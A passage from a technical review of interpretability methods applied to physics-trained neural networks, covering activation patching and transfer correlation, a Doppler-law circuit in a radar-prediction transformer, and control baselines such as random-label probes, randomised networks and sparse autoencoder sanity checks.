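which is the same oscillation at a later moment, with its strength unchanged. Hu and colleagues let the angle vary smoothly over time and fitted it to a target flow. The target was the network's own prediction, shifted by eight frames, or about a third of a cycle.

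| Intervention | Share of the squared error removed |
|---|---|
| Rotating pairs of sparse autoencoder features | 26.1% |
| Rotating pairs of principal components | 16.0% |
| Rotating pairs of raw activations | 4.1% |
| Adding a constant to features | 0.0% |
| Multiplying features | −118.6% |
| Fixing features at a constant value | −494.1% |

A negative number means the intervention increased the error. If the researchers had tried only the last three methods, they might have concluded that the features had no useful role in the oscillation. A steering experiment can therefore fail because of the type of intervention rather than the feature.

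The comparison between sparse features and the alternatives is less certain. Hu and colleagues used the same simulation to choose the best settings and measure the final results, and they tested only one time shift. Some of the sparse autoencoder's advantage may come from having more pairs to choose from, since its 1,024 features allow more than 500,000 pairs and the 128 raw activations allow about 8,000. The researchers write that only the sparse features brought the prediction closer to the target than it was without steering, but their results show an improvement for all three rotations.

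## Whether a network uses the quantity it encodes, 2026

The steering experiments on GraphCast and the quantum-state networks showed that a feature can affect the output, but didn't measure how much a network relies on a known quantity. In July 2026, Liao and Cao proposed a way to measure this.

### Overwriting a pendulum's energy

Their main example is the pendulum network described earlier, which takes the current angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$ as input. With unit mass and length, the energy is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}\omega^2 - g\cos\theta$, where $g$ is the strength of gravity. The test has four steps.

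1. Fit a linear probe for the energy to the hidden layer's activations $\mathbf{h}$. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$.
2. Pick a target state $s$ and a donor state $s'$, and overwrite the target's value along $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ with the donor's.
3. Let the network complete one prediction from the altered activations.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, and correlate the change in the output with the difference in energy.

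The second step is activation patching restricted to one direction:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h}(s) + \big(\hat{\mathbf{u}}\cdot\mathbf{h}(s') - \hat{\mathbf{u}}\cdot\mathbf{h}(s)\big)\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}.$$

For example, let $\hat{\mathbf{u}} = (0.8, 0.6)$, and let the activations be (5, 0) for the target and (5, 5) for the donor. Their values along $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ are 4 and 7, so the patch adds $3\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ and gives (7.4, 1.8). The value along $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ is now 7, and the part at right angles to $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ is unchanged.

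Liao and Cao call the result of the fourth step the *transfer correlation*,

$$\tau = \mathrm{corr}(\Delta y, \Delta E),$$

where $\Delta y$ is the change in one number taken from the output and $\Delta E$ is the donor's energy minus the target's. If the output follows the donor's energy, $\tau$ is close to 1.

The two controls are a probe fitted to shuffled energies and a patch along a random direction. Both must give a $\tau$ near zero.

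Despite the probe's perfect score, $\tau$ for the next state was −0.01. Liao and Cao then froze the network and trained a small extra network, called a *head*, to calculate the pendulum's turning point from the same activations. The turning point is the largest angle of the swing and depends only on the energy. For this output, $\tau$ was +0.97.

### A head that has to use the energy

The second result is partly automatic. Suppose the head is linear and calculates the energy just as the probe does, as $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$. Since $\mathbf{w}$ points along $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$, the patch changes the head's output by

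$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}(s') - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}(s),$$

which is the probe's estimate of the donor's energy minus its estimate of the target's. With an accurate probe, $\tau$ is therefore close to 1 whatever the original network learned to do. A head for the turning point should behave similarly, because the turning point rises with the energy.

Liao and Cao expect the objection that their contrast is trivial. They answer that the probe, the activations and the patch are identical in both tests, so the difference must come from the training objective. They add that changing only the output formula can turn an unused quantity into a used one. Finally, they argue that their measure predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data, which it could not do if the contrast were merely true by definition.

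The first argument doesn't remove the problem, because the new objective belongs to the head, not the original network. But the head is still a useful check on the method, because it shows that the patch is large enough to change an output that depends on energy. The near-zero result for the next state is therefore not due to a weak patch.

The +0.97 figure is also an unstable measure of how much the head uses the energy. A second, more conservative estimate for the pendulum gave +0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.28.

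### Changes that cancel

The near-zero result has a different weakness, because $\tau$ can be near zero even when the network uses the energy. Liao and Cao describe the next-state output in their correlation as a single coordinate of the prediction. Suppose that coordinate is the angular velocity, and the target pendulum passes its lowest point at +2 or −2. The donor passes the same point at +3, so its energy is higher by 2.5. If the network relied fully on the energy, the patch would change its prediction from about +2 to +3 in one case and from about −2 to −3 in the other. The same energy difference would produce opposite changes, so $\tau$ would be near zero.

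The comparison with random directions would not reveal this, because the changes also cancel in the slope it uses. Calculating the energy of the predicted state instead of using one coordinate would avoid the problem. Liao and Cao are probably right about the pendulum anyway, since its network can make this prediction without the energy.

Cancellation may also explain a general rule they propose. They find that $\tau$ for the next state is near zero when the conserved quantity is a non-linear function of the outputs, as energy is, and clearly different from zero when it is linear, as momentum is. Total momentum is a sum of velocities, so changing it shifts the predicted velocities the same way in every state, and these shifts do not cancel. For two masses joined by a spring, they give $\tau$ as −1.02 in some places and −0.69 in another. A correlation cannot be below −1, so −1.02 must be an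 error or a different measure, perhaps a slope.

To support their second argument, they kept the same momentum $P$ but trained an output for $\mathrm{asinh}(P)$ instead of the velocities, and $\tau$ rose to +0.60. Because asinh is an increasing function, the new task was to output the momentum on a different scale. This is another case of training on the quantity itself, although they say that only the algebra of the output changed.

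### Two probe scores for the wave equation

Liao and Cao repeated the test on several other systems.

| System | Quantity | Probe $R^2$ | $\tau$, next state | $\tau$, output trained on the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Particle around a centre of force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
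| Kepler orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Wave equation | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.97 |

These are less varied than they look, because the particle and the Kepler orbit obey the same inverse-square law.

The wave equation's probe score is 0.99 in the table but 0.13 in part of the text because the two scores belong to different networks. The network that predicts the wave's next state scored 0.13, and a second network, trained to output the energy, scored 0.99. The table places the second network's probe score beside the first network's $\tau$ of 0.00. A linear probe can barely read the energy from the first network, so the wave equation is not an example of a network that encodes energy without using it.

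Linearity plausibly explains the difference between the wave and the pendulum. The wave equation is linear, so a network can predict the next state as a weighted sum of the present values, without calculating the squares that make up the energy. The pendulum's motion depends on the sine of its angle, so its network must compute non-linear functions of angle and velocity, and a probe can combine many of these into a good estimate of the energy.

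This also casts doubt on what the pendulum's perfect probe score shows. When Liao and Cao gave the pendulum network a bottleneck two neurons wide, the probe's $R^2$ fell to about 0.003, although those neurons still held the state, which determines the energy. The original network's high score may come mostly from its many non-linear neurons. Probing an untrained network of the same width would test this, but neither of their controls does.

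### Copies that the patch leaves unchanged

The overwriting test can also miss redundant copies. Suppose one neuron holds the energy $E$ and another holds $E^2$. The probe can put all its weight on the first neuron and score 1.00. If later layers read only the second, overwriting the first has no effect on the output, even though the network uses the energy.

Liao and Cao found signs of such copies in networks that had to use the energy. They trained pendulum networks of different widths on a target that depends on the energy.

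| Neurons in the hidden layer | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe $R^2$ | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| $\tau$ | +0.36 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.37 | +0.19 |

The widest network had a $\tau$ of only 0.19 on a task that requires the energy. Liao and Cao attribute this to redundant copies and treat their values of $\tau$ as lower bounds on use. A high value is therefore convincing, but their main claim depends on low values, and a low lower bound doesn't show how much the network uses the quantity. They partly addressed this by patching 5 or 16 directions at once in the pendulum network, and the next state still did not respond.

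In other networks, changing a quantity can require editing many directions. According to *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026), researchers could steer the direction of motion in a video model only by changing dozens of independent probe directions. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, edited the velocity of one of two colliding objects in a network with 192 hidden values, using a single patch and then letting the network run for 12 steps. Patches restricted to one or two directions failed, but four directions were enough. This is weaker evidence for redundant copies, because the experiment's four velocity components, two for each object, may each need just one direction.

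The probe may also find the wrong direction. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in a language model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, but removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%. Liao and Cao chose the layer where the probe scored best, which can also be the wrong one. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) describes a language model in which information about a conversation partner's expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, but patching it there had no effect. Patching started to have an effect near layer 36.

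Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used the same patching formula to show the opposite error, in which a patch can succeed even though the network does not use the quantity. Suppose one neuron encodes the quantity as +1 or −1 but has no effect on the output, and a second neuron controls the output but normally stays at 0. Patching from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives (0, 1), which switches on the second neuron and changes the output. A probe is less likely to choose this diagonal, because the second neuron carries no information about the quantity. The risk is greater when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most.

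### Poseidon-B

Liao and Cao also tested a large model they had not trained, Poseidon-B, which has 158 million parameters. It belongs to a family of foundation models for fluids and similar systems that Herde, Raonić and colleagues introduced in *Poseidon* (2024). Poseidon-B takes the density, pressure and two velocity components on a flat grid and predicts them at a later time.

For 512 fluid flows, a probe at the model's narrowest layer recovered the kinetic energy with an $R^2$ of 0.92. Overwriting the energy value encoded in that layer gave a $\tau$ of +0.06 for the model's own prediction and +0.85 for a head trained to output the energy. Kinetic energy is only approximately conserved in these flows.

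The flows that Liao and Cao call "real" trajectories are numerical solutions of the fluid equations, unlike the artificial velocity fields in some of their other tests. They come from the NS-Sines dataset. *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026) lists this dataset among those used to train Poseidon, so the test covers kinds of flow the model was trained on.

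The model's design could also explain the low value of $\tau$. *PDE foundation models are skillful AI weather emulators for the Martian atmosphere* (2026) describes Poseidon as essentially a *U-Net*, a network that narrows and then widens again, with side connections that carry information from early layers directly to late ones. A patch at the narrowest layer doesn't change that information, so the prediction could still depend on energy through the side connections.

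Liao and Cao also patched a layer closer to the output, this time with artificial velocity fields. The kinetic energy still had almost no effect there ($\tau = -0.04$), but the total horizontal velocity did ($\tau = +0.36$). They take this as support for their rule about linear and non-linear quantities. Cancellation would produce the same result if the measured output is a signed velocity, because extra kinetic energy speeds up flow in both directions.

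### Twelve models in two groups

Liao and Cao trained twelve models on a task with a built-in shortcut and calculated the *deployment gap*, which is $\tau$ for the head minus $\tau$ for the model's own output. A probe recovered the relevant quantity with an $R^2$ of 1.00 in every model. The gap correlated with accuracy on unfamiliar data at $r = +0.97$.

The twelve models form two groups of six. One group relied on the shortcut, with a gap of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14. The other had a gap of about +0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. Any measure that differs clearly between two such tight groups will have a correlation with accuracy near 1, so this result is closer to one comparison than to twelve. It shows that patching detected a difference that the probe score missed. Training models that rely on the shortcut to different degrees would test whether the gap can predict smaller differences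 in accuracy.

The gap is also defined oddly for this purpose, because a model whose output relies heavily on the quantity has a high $\tau$ for that output, which makes the gap smaller. For a model that uses the right physics, the first $\tau$ alone would be easier to interpret.

### From walking to radar signals

The second study from July 2026 looked for the parts of a network that make it follow a given physical law. The network was a transformer that Chen, Parker and Arora trained in *MoCap2Radar* (2025) to predict what a radar would record as a person walks. Its input is the positions of 53 markers on the body over about a second. Its output is a spectrum, which gives the strength of the radar signal at each frequency.

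Radar waves that bounce off a moving object return at a slightly different frequency. The *Doppler law* gives the shift as

$$f = \frac{2v}{\lambda},$$

where $v$ is the object's *radial velocity* (how fast its distance from the radar changes) and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. This radar operates at 5.8 GHz, so its wavelength is about 5.2 cm and a radial velocity of 1 metre per second shifts the frequency by about 39 Hz. Neither the velocity nor the law was part of the network's input.

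Chen, Parker and Arora found in *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models Learn?* (2026) that prediction error was a poor guide to whether such networks follow the law. Removing the attention between time frames from one version raised its average error by less than 3%, but the correlation between its average predicted frequency and the frequency expected from the motion fell from 0.93 to 0.30.

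### Altered walks and the consistency score

Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, tested the network on *counterfactual* motions, which are altered versions of recorded walks. They split each marker's movement between frames into a part along the line to the radar and a part at right angles to it. They multiplied the first part by a number $\alpha$, kept the second part, and added the movements up from the original starting position:

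$$\mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{x}'_{t-1} + \alpha\,\Delta\mathbf{x}^{\text{radial}}_t + \Delta\mathbf{x}^{\text{sideways}}_t.$$

If a marker moves 3 mm towards the radar and 4 mm sideways, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ reduces the movement towards the radar to 1.5 mm and leaves the sideways movement unchanged. Setting $\alpha = -1$ makes the marker move 3 mm away from the radar instead. Under the Doppler law, every frequency shift must change by the same factor $\alpha$.

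They reduced each predicted spectrum to its average frequency, weighted by signal power. For each $\alpha$, they fitted a line through zero to the new averages plotted against the original ones. Its slope, $m_{\text{net}}(\alpha)$, should match the slope $m_{\text{law}}(\alpha)$ from the Doppler law, which is approximately $\alpha$. The consistency score is

$$M = 1 - \frac{\sum_\alpha \big(m_{\text{net}}(\alpha) - m_{\text{law}}(\alpha)\big)^2}{\sum_\alpha \big(m_{\text{law}}(\alpha) - \bar{m}_{\text{law}}\big)^2},$$

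where $\bar{m}_{\text{law}}$ is the average of $m_{\text{law}}$. Suppose $\alpha$ takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and the network's slopes are −0.6, 0 and 1. The score is $1 - 0.16/2 = 0.92$. A network that ignored the change would have a slope of 1 every time and a score of $1 - 5/2 = -1.5$.

The actual network scored 0.988. However, the slope compares the network's new output only with its own original output, so a network that halved every frequency would still score 1. In the earlier paper, a simple network without attention scored 0.65 on a similar measure, although its average frequencies had almost no correlation with the expected ones. The transformer passed the correlation test as well, scoring 0.945.

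The slope can also hide errors in individual frames, because frames with large frequency shifts affect it most. In the earlier paper, when Chen and colleagues reversed the motion, the same type of transformer gave a shift with the correct sign in only about 70% of frames, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The range where the law should hold

The radar can measure radial velocities only up to 2.6 metres per second. The body's fastest radial velocity in the training data was 2.24 metres per second, so speeding up a walk by more than a factor of $2.6/2.24 \approx 1.16$ could take it above this limit. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated the score only for $\alpha$ between −1.16 and 1.16.

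Without this limit, the score would penalise the network for failing to predict signals that the radar could not have recorded correctly. Testing only the original walks would let the network score well without responding correctly to a change in speed. The network followed the law closely inside the range but diverged from it outside.

The test requires little extrapolation in speed, because it raises the top speed by only 16% and the training walks already included several speeds. The altered motions are still new as whole movements, because the test changes the radial motion without changing the sideways motion. Chen and colleagues did not try speeding up only part of the body.

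### Half the components, 91% of the consistency

They next looked for a *circuit*, a set of components that accounts for the network's consistency with the law. The network has 18 components. Eight attention heads and one feed-forward block handle relations between markers, and another eight heads and one block handle relations between time frames.

They ran the network on the original walk but replaced the activations of selected components with those from the altered walk. If these components carry the response to the change in speed, the output should change as the law predicts. They then replaced the activations of all the other components instead, which should produce little response.

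Chen and colleagues built the circuit by adding one component at a time, choosing whichever improved the score most, and then removing any that were unnecessary. Three components kept about half of the original score. Nine kept 91%, with a score of about 0.90, while the other nine scored about −2.5. Components with no response at all would score about −2.2 over this range, so the other nine contributed almost nothing on their own. When they took the circuit's replacement activations from an unrelated moment of the walk, the score fell to about −2.1, so the result depends on the matching motion and not just on disturbing the right components.

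The circuit is larger than "half the components" suggests, because it includes both feed-forward blocks. The nine excluded components are all attention heads, and seven of them compare markers within one frame. Chen and colleagues searched for the circuit and scored it on the same recordings. They did not report how well other sets of nine components perform, so this may not be the only circuit that works.

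### Where the velocity appears

The network receives positions, so it has to calculate velocity by comparing frames. Linear probes showed that it does this in the attention between frames. Before that step, a probe for each marker's radial velocity had an $R^2$ of 0.02. No single attention head in the circuit scored above 0.21, but the heads together reached 0.76.

The nine components outside the circuit also encoded some of the velocity, with an $R^2$ of 0.35, but changing the motion only in those components did not make the output follow the Doppler law. This is another case where a probe decodes information from activations that contribute little to the behaviour under test.

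Researchers can patch two parts of an attention head separately: the pattern, which determines how much each frame draws on the others, and the values, which are the information it draws. Replacing only the patterns in the circuit gave a score of about 0.64, and replacing only the values gave about −0.32. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network measures velocity by comparing two frames, and that the attention patterns set a short time gap between them for fast motion and a longer one for slow motion.

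That explanation is hard to reconcile with the patching result. When the altered walk is slower, the patched network combines the slow walk's attention patterns with the original walk's positions. If the network uses displacement as a measure of speed, a longer gap between the original positions would give a larger displacement and so a higher frequency, but the frequency fell. The gaps might be shorter for slow motion, or the shape of the attention patterns might itself encode the speed. Measuring the gaps at different values of $\alpha$ would help decide between these explanations.

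Chen and colleagues also removed all radial motion and varied only the sideways motion, which should cause no Doppler shift to a first approximation. The network's response was small, as expected.

These experiments show which components produce the Doppler response but do not show that those components use the velocity that the probe reads. The patches replaced whole activations or whole attention patterns, which also contain other information about the walk. A researcher could test whether the circuit uses the velocity by applying Liao and Cao's method, overwriting only the velocity directions in the circuit's activations with values from the altered walk, and checking whether the predicted frequency changes by the factor $\alpha$.

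## What a rediscovery says about the interpretability method

Suppose a researcher uses a sparse autoencoder to find the magnetisation inside a network trained on a magnet, then applies the same method to a network trained on an unfamiliar material and finds a feature that behaves like an order parameter nobody has described. The first finding shows that the method can find a concept that is there, but not how often it produces false positives, so it is not enough to justify trusting the second.

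### Hits and false alarms

Call the share of networks containing a concept in which the method finds it the *hit rate*. Call the share of networks lacking the concept in which the method "finds" it anyway the *false-alarm rate*. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{present} \mid \text{found})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{found})} = \frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} \times \frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

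If a method with a 95% hit rate is applied to 100 networks that contain the concept and 100 that lack it, it produces 95 correct positive findings. With a false-alarm rate of 60%, it also produces 60 wrong ones, so 61% of its positive findings are correct (95 of 155). With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it produces 5 wrong ones, so 95% are correct (95 of 100).

| False-alarm rate | Confidence if half the networks contain the concept | Confidence if a tenth do |
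|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 15% |
| 5% | 95% | 68% |

Raising the hit rate to 100% would only lift the 61% to 62.5%. So once a method works fairly often, testing it on networks without the concept is at least as important as finding further successes. The right-hand column is probably closer to the situation with unknown physics, because most guesses about an unfamiliar system are wrong, whereas magnetisation was an obvious candidate before anyone trained a network on a magnet.

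Showing that a method has a low false-alarm rate takes many networks. If a method gives no false alarms on 20 networks that lack the concept, its true rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Bringing that upper limit below 5% takes 59 such networks, again with no false alarms.

A false match also becomes more likely as the number of candidate features grows. Suppose each irrelevant feature independently has a one in 10,000 chance of matching a given quantity well enough to convince the researcher. With the 256 features that Qi and Earls used for quantum magnets, the chance of at least one false match is about 2.5%. With the 22,528 that Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used for Walrus, it is about 89%.

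### Probes on random labels

Language-model researchers met this problem early. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe that identifies parts of speech reads them from the network or learns the task itself. They gave every word a random label from the same 45 part-of-speech categories and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined the probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

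| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have done nearly as well on meaningless labels. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked the network's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer (96.6%) than on the first, but more selective (31.4).

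*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to the control task. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's label, so the task is a poor imitation of a language task.

In physics, the corresponding control can be too easy to pass. Liao and Cao's controls included a probe fitted to shuffled energies. A probe can memorise arbitrary labels for words because words recur thousands of times, but a pendulum's exact state hardly ever recurs, so a probe fitted to shuffled energies will fail on new states whatever the network has learned. A harder control would be a smooth but physically meaningless function of the angle and velocity, such as $\sin 3\theta + \omega^3$. If a probe recovered that function as well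 as it recovers the energy, the energy's high score would show only that the layer contains many varied functions of the state.

How a researcher shuffles the labels also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which of a language model's hidden states lead to success when patched in. States from early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

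The enstrophy study of Walrus shuffled the enstrophy values in time, which removed their steady decline. It needed a control that kept the decline, such as shuffling the values among simulations at each time step, to test whether a feature tracks anything more specific than that decline.

### Networks with random weights

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a network's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that such a map should change when the network's weights are replaced with random ones. For example, the gradient of the function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is $(w_1, w_2)$, so a map based on the gradient changes with the weights. They randomised whole networks, successive layers and single layers, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels.

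According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. For a handwritten zero, most methods gave much the same map whether the network was trained on correct or random labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps did not depend on the weights or the training data.

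A method may also fail a test because of the test images. When an image shows a single digit on a blank background, almost any map will highlight the digit. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a version of the test with several objects in each image, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed that version, so its failure on the original test does not show that its maps are always uninformative.

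The problem extends well beyond saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for testing thousands of locations. The paper repeats the exercise on a language model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a simple probe classified the reviews better than chance. The paper also collects reports of sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other causal methods producing plausible explanations of random networks.

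Correcting for the number of tests removes the weak correlations, but the probe still succeeds. A random layer passes on information about its input, so the sentiment really is encoded there. The false alarm is the further claim that the network learned to represent it. So whether a random network counts as "lacking the concept" depends on the claim being tested.

Different comparisons suit different claims. Randomising one block of a network tests whether that block's training matters. A partly trained network shows whether a quantity was readable before the network became good at its task. Randomly rotating the activations tests claims about individual neurons, but it doesn't test an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate to match. These comparisons need not take much compute. With only 20 randomised networks, chance would make the trained network's result the strongest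 less than 5% of the time.

Physics can supply a harder kind of negative example, a trained network that performs well without using the concept. For the cold spin chain, Seif and colleagues' network classified every film correctly without computing the dissipated work. Detecting the dissipated work in that network would be a false positive, and a comparison with random weights might not reveal the error.

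### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

A randomised network tests whether the network's training matters, and randomising the interpretability tool does the same for the tool's training. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the tool this way on language models with three baselines. The first fixed the feature directions at random values. The second fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. The third, called soft-frozen, let each direction move during training but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

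They compared these with fully trained sparse autoencoders on four standard measures.

| Measure | Fully trained | Baselines (headline figure) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

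In the editing test, for instance, changing features should make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language Parisians speak.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot show that a sparse autoencoder has found meaningful features. That seems right, but the closest matches come mostly from the soft-frozen baseline, which is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that training favours, whereas two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space they studied typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could therefore align the soft-frozen features with favoured directions much more closely than chance would.

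With completely fixed directions, the explained share fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. But they matched the trained version at detecting a concept from one feature, scoring 0.70. This measure is closest to what physicists do when they search for the feature that best matches a known quantity.

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, included a random baseline in a study of two models that summarise satellite images. In one model, 88% of the trained features matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, while the model's raw dimensions matched a median of 12. This is weak evidence that the features are specific, because most matched no group and features with fixed random directions were just as narrow. The researchers attribute the narrowness to sparsity. Learning the directions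 did improve reconstruction, leaving an eighth as much variation unexplained as the random directions did.

For the quantum magnets, Qi and Earls used an untrained network as their comparison. That comparison can't replace this baseline, because a sparse autoencoder with random directions, applied to the trained network, might still have matched the magnetisation well.

### Planted answers

A researcher has to know all the real features to measure how many a method misses. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They told each sparse autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a real network. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with a learned direction exceeded 0.8.

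When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, so recovering them was possible. Another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67% of the variation. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, every design explained 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. They found almost only the most common ones.

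This matters for physics because the interesting events are often rare. Tropical cyclones occupy about one in 10,000 points in the GraphCast data, which would make a cyclone feature rarer than about two-thirds of the planted ones. MacMillan and Ouellette still found one using TopK. But failing to find a feature, as happened with blocking events, is weak evidence that the model does not represent the phenomenon.

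A researcher can also write a program, translate it into a network's weights, and check whether an interpretability method recovers the program. Such a network computes something, unlike the source of artificial activations, and the researcher knows which quantities it uses as well as which it encodes. Carrasquilla and Melko's three threshold neurons and the vortex layers that Beach and colleagues fixed at the correct values are small examples from the earlier phase-transition studies. However, hand-built weights may be much tidier than trained ones. Training from a random start never reached the vortex solution, so a method that works on the hand-built version might fail on anything that training produces.

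Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, keep the trained network and make the inputs artificial. Their images, tables and time series consist of separate parts, and they define a part's true importance as the change in the network's output when they remove it:

$$g_j = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x} \setminus S_j),$$

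where $S_j$ is the part. They report significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested. The definition has the same blind spot for redundancy as patching: if either of two parts is enough for the network's answer, both get an importance of zero.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also note that "ground truth" can mean either what produced the data or what the network does with the data. Known physics describes what produced the data, but an interpretability method should recover what the network does, which can be different. For example, Arnold and Schäfer's ideal Ising classifier uses the energy, so a method that didn't find the magnetisation in it would be correct.

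### Known physics as a test bed

Physics still has advantages for testing interpretability methods that are hard to find elsewhere. Dissipated work has an exact definition, unlike "sentiment" or "truthfulness". For some tasks, theory also gives the best possible output for every input, which limits what a good network can be computing. Researchers can simulate as much data as they want, including cases chosen to separate correlated quantities. They can also remove the concept being tested from the data and train a matching set of networks that have no reason to learn it.

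The most obvious weakness is that the researcher knows what to look for, which can influence how they set up the study and when they stop searching. Selective publication can also bias the evidence. If 20 groups try a method that works 30% of the time and only the successes are published, readers will see about six successes and no failures. Some failures are published, including those on Walrus and on planetary orbits, but nobody can calculate a success rate from published papers without knowing how many attempts went unreported.

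Many of the clearest results come from networks with a single hidden layer or a bottleneck of one or two neurons, which have few places to represent a quantity. A method's hit rate on those networks may not carry over to larger ones, such as weather models. Larger models provide some checks, but with more mixed results.

Posner and colleagues raise the more basic objection that interpretability research explains the model rather than the world. They contrast two cases from biology. In networks trained on proteins, sparse autoencoders recovered features for known binding sites and structural motifs. In networks trained on single cells, the attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others, so even a perfect interpretation of those networks would be a poor account of gene regulation.

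With known physics, the researcher notices such a mismatch because the result differs from the textbook. Unknown physics requires two separate inferences, from the method's output to the network and from the network to the world, and rediscoveries mostly test the first. Wetzel and colleagues are more optimistic about the second. They argue that an imperfect model can still produce real understanding if scientists investigate it further, much as idealised models do. But they accept that a network's features may look arbitrary to a human, and that nothing guarantees its concepts will match ours. On either view, a formula extracted from a network is a hypothesis that still needs to be tested by experiment.

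### What a blind test would require

The researcher's prior knowledge is the easiest of these weaknesses to remove. One team could train the networks and a second team could interpret them without knowing which system the data came from. The first team would strip the units and variable names from the data. Physics suits this well because the first team can invent a law that appears in no textbook, such as a force that falls as $r^{-2.3}$ and depends on a hidden property of each particle.

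Some of the networks would have to lack the concept, and the second team must not know how many. Otherwise the test would measure only how often the method finds the concept when it is present. The best negative examples would be networks that predict equally well by using a shortcut, since random networks would be easy to spot.

The second team would also have to commit to its answers before seeing the solution. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a network's workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Here that could mean submitting a formula, a confidence level, and a prediction of how altering a particular activation will change the output. Another group using the same method should reach the same answer. When several explanations fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends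 reporting all of them, and a fair scoring rule would have to allow for that.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) meet some of these conditions in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained sparse autoencoders on an image model's activations without concept labels, then checked whether the features matched known categories of object. They found a feature that passed their threshold for 26% of the categories, compared with 8% for principal component analysis. But they used labels from the training images to choose the layer and the best sparse autoencoder, and labels again to pick out the matching feature for each category, so a researcher looking for an unknown concept could not take either step.

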